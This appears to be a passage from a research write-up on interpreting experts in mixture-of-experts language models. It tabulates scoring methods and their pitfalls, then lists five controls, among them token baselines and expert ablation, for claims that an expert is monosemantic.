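| RouterInterp score | Routing: how well a description predicts selection | Token cues and easy negative passages | Token baseline and negatives from the same passage |
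| Vocabulary-based score | Routing or expert output: how unusual the tokens are | Repeated tokens and small samples | Compare contexts with the same token, and draw whole passages at random |
| Judged coherence of top tokens | Routing: how related a word list looks | Narrow vocabulary | Show the judge the surrounding text |
| Number of topic clusters (lower is better) | Routing: how varied the supporting latents are | Clusters of unequal size | Shuffle the latents among experts |
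| Share of latents on a theme | Expert output: how much of it fits one theme | Choosing clear examples | Score a random sample of experts |
| Share of interpretable groups | Sequence of experts or clusters: whether its tokens fit together | Repeated words and very small groups | Match group sizes and count distinct tokens |

No single measure covers all of these levels, but a study that calls an expert monosemantic should include at least the following controls.

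1. Compare contexts that share a token. For the colon expert, this means checking whether its selection and output differ between code, lists and times of day. To test whether the expert has a function beyond the token, the study should also include different tokens with the same use.
2. Report how well the current and previous tokens alone predict the result. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written from frequent pairs of tokens scored as well as those written from whole passages, so a description has to beat this baseline to show that it captures more than local wording.
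3. Sample the full range of activation, from tokens on which the expert barely contributes to those on which it contributes most. The sample should include text that the model generates, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing on a prompt doesn't reliably predict routing on the answer.
4. Use a realistic share of positive examples, and report the score for always answering yes. For an expert that runs on one token in eight, that score is 0.22.
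5. Remove the expert and measure how the model's predictions change, both where the description applies and elsewhere. Removing another expert with a similar load provides a comparison. If the damage is large on text that the description doesn't cover, the expert has other functions, however well its label scored.
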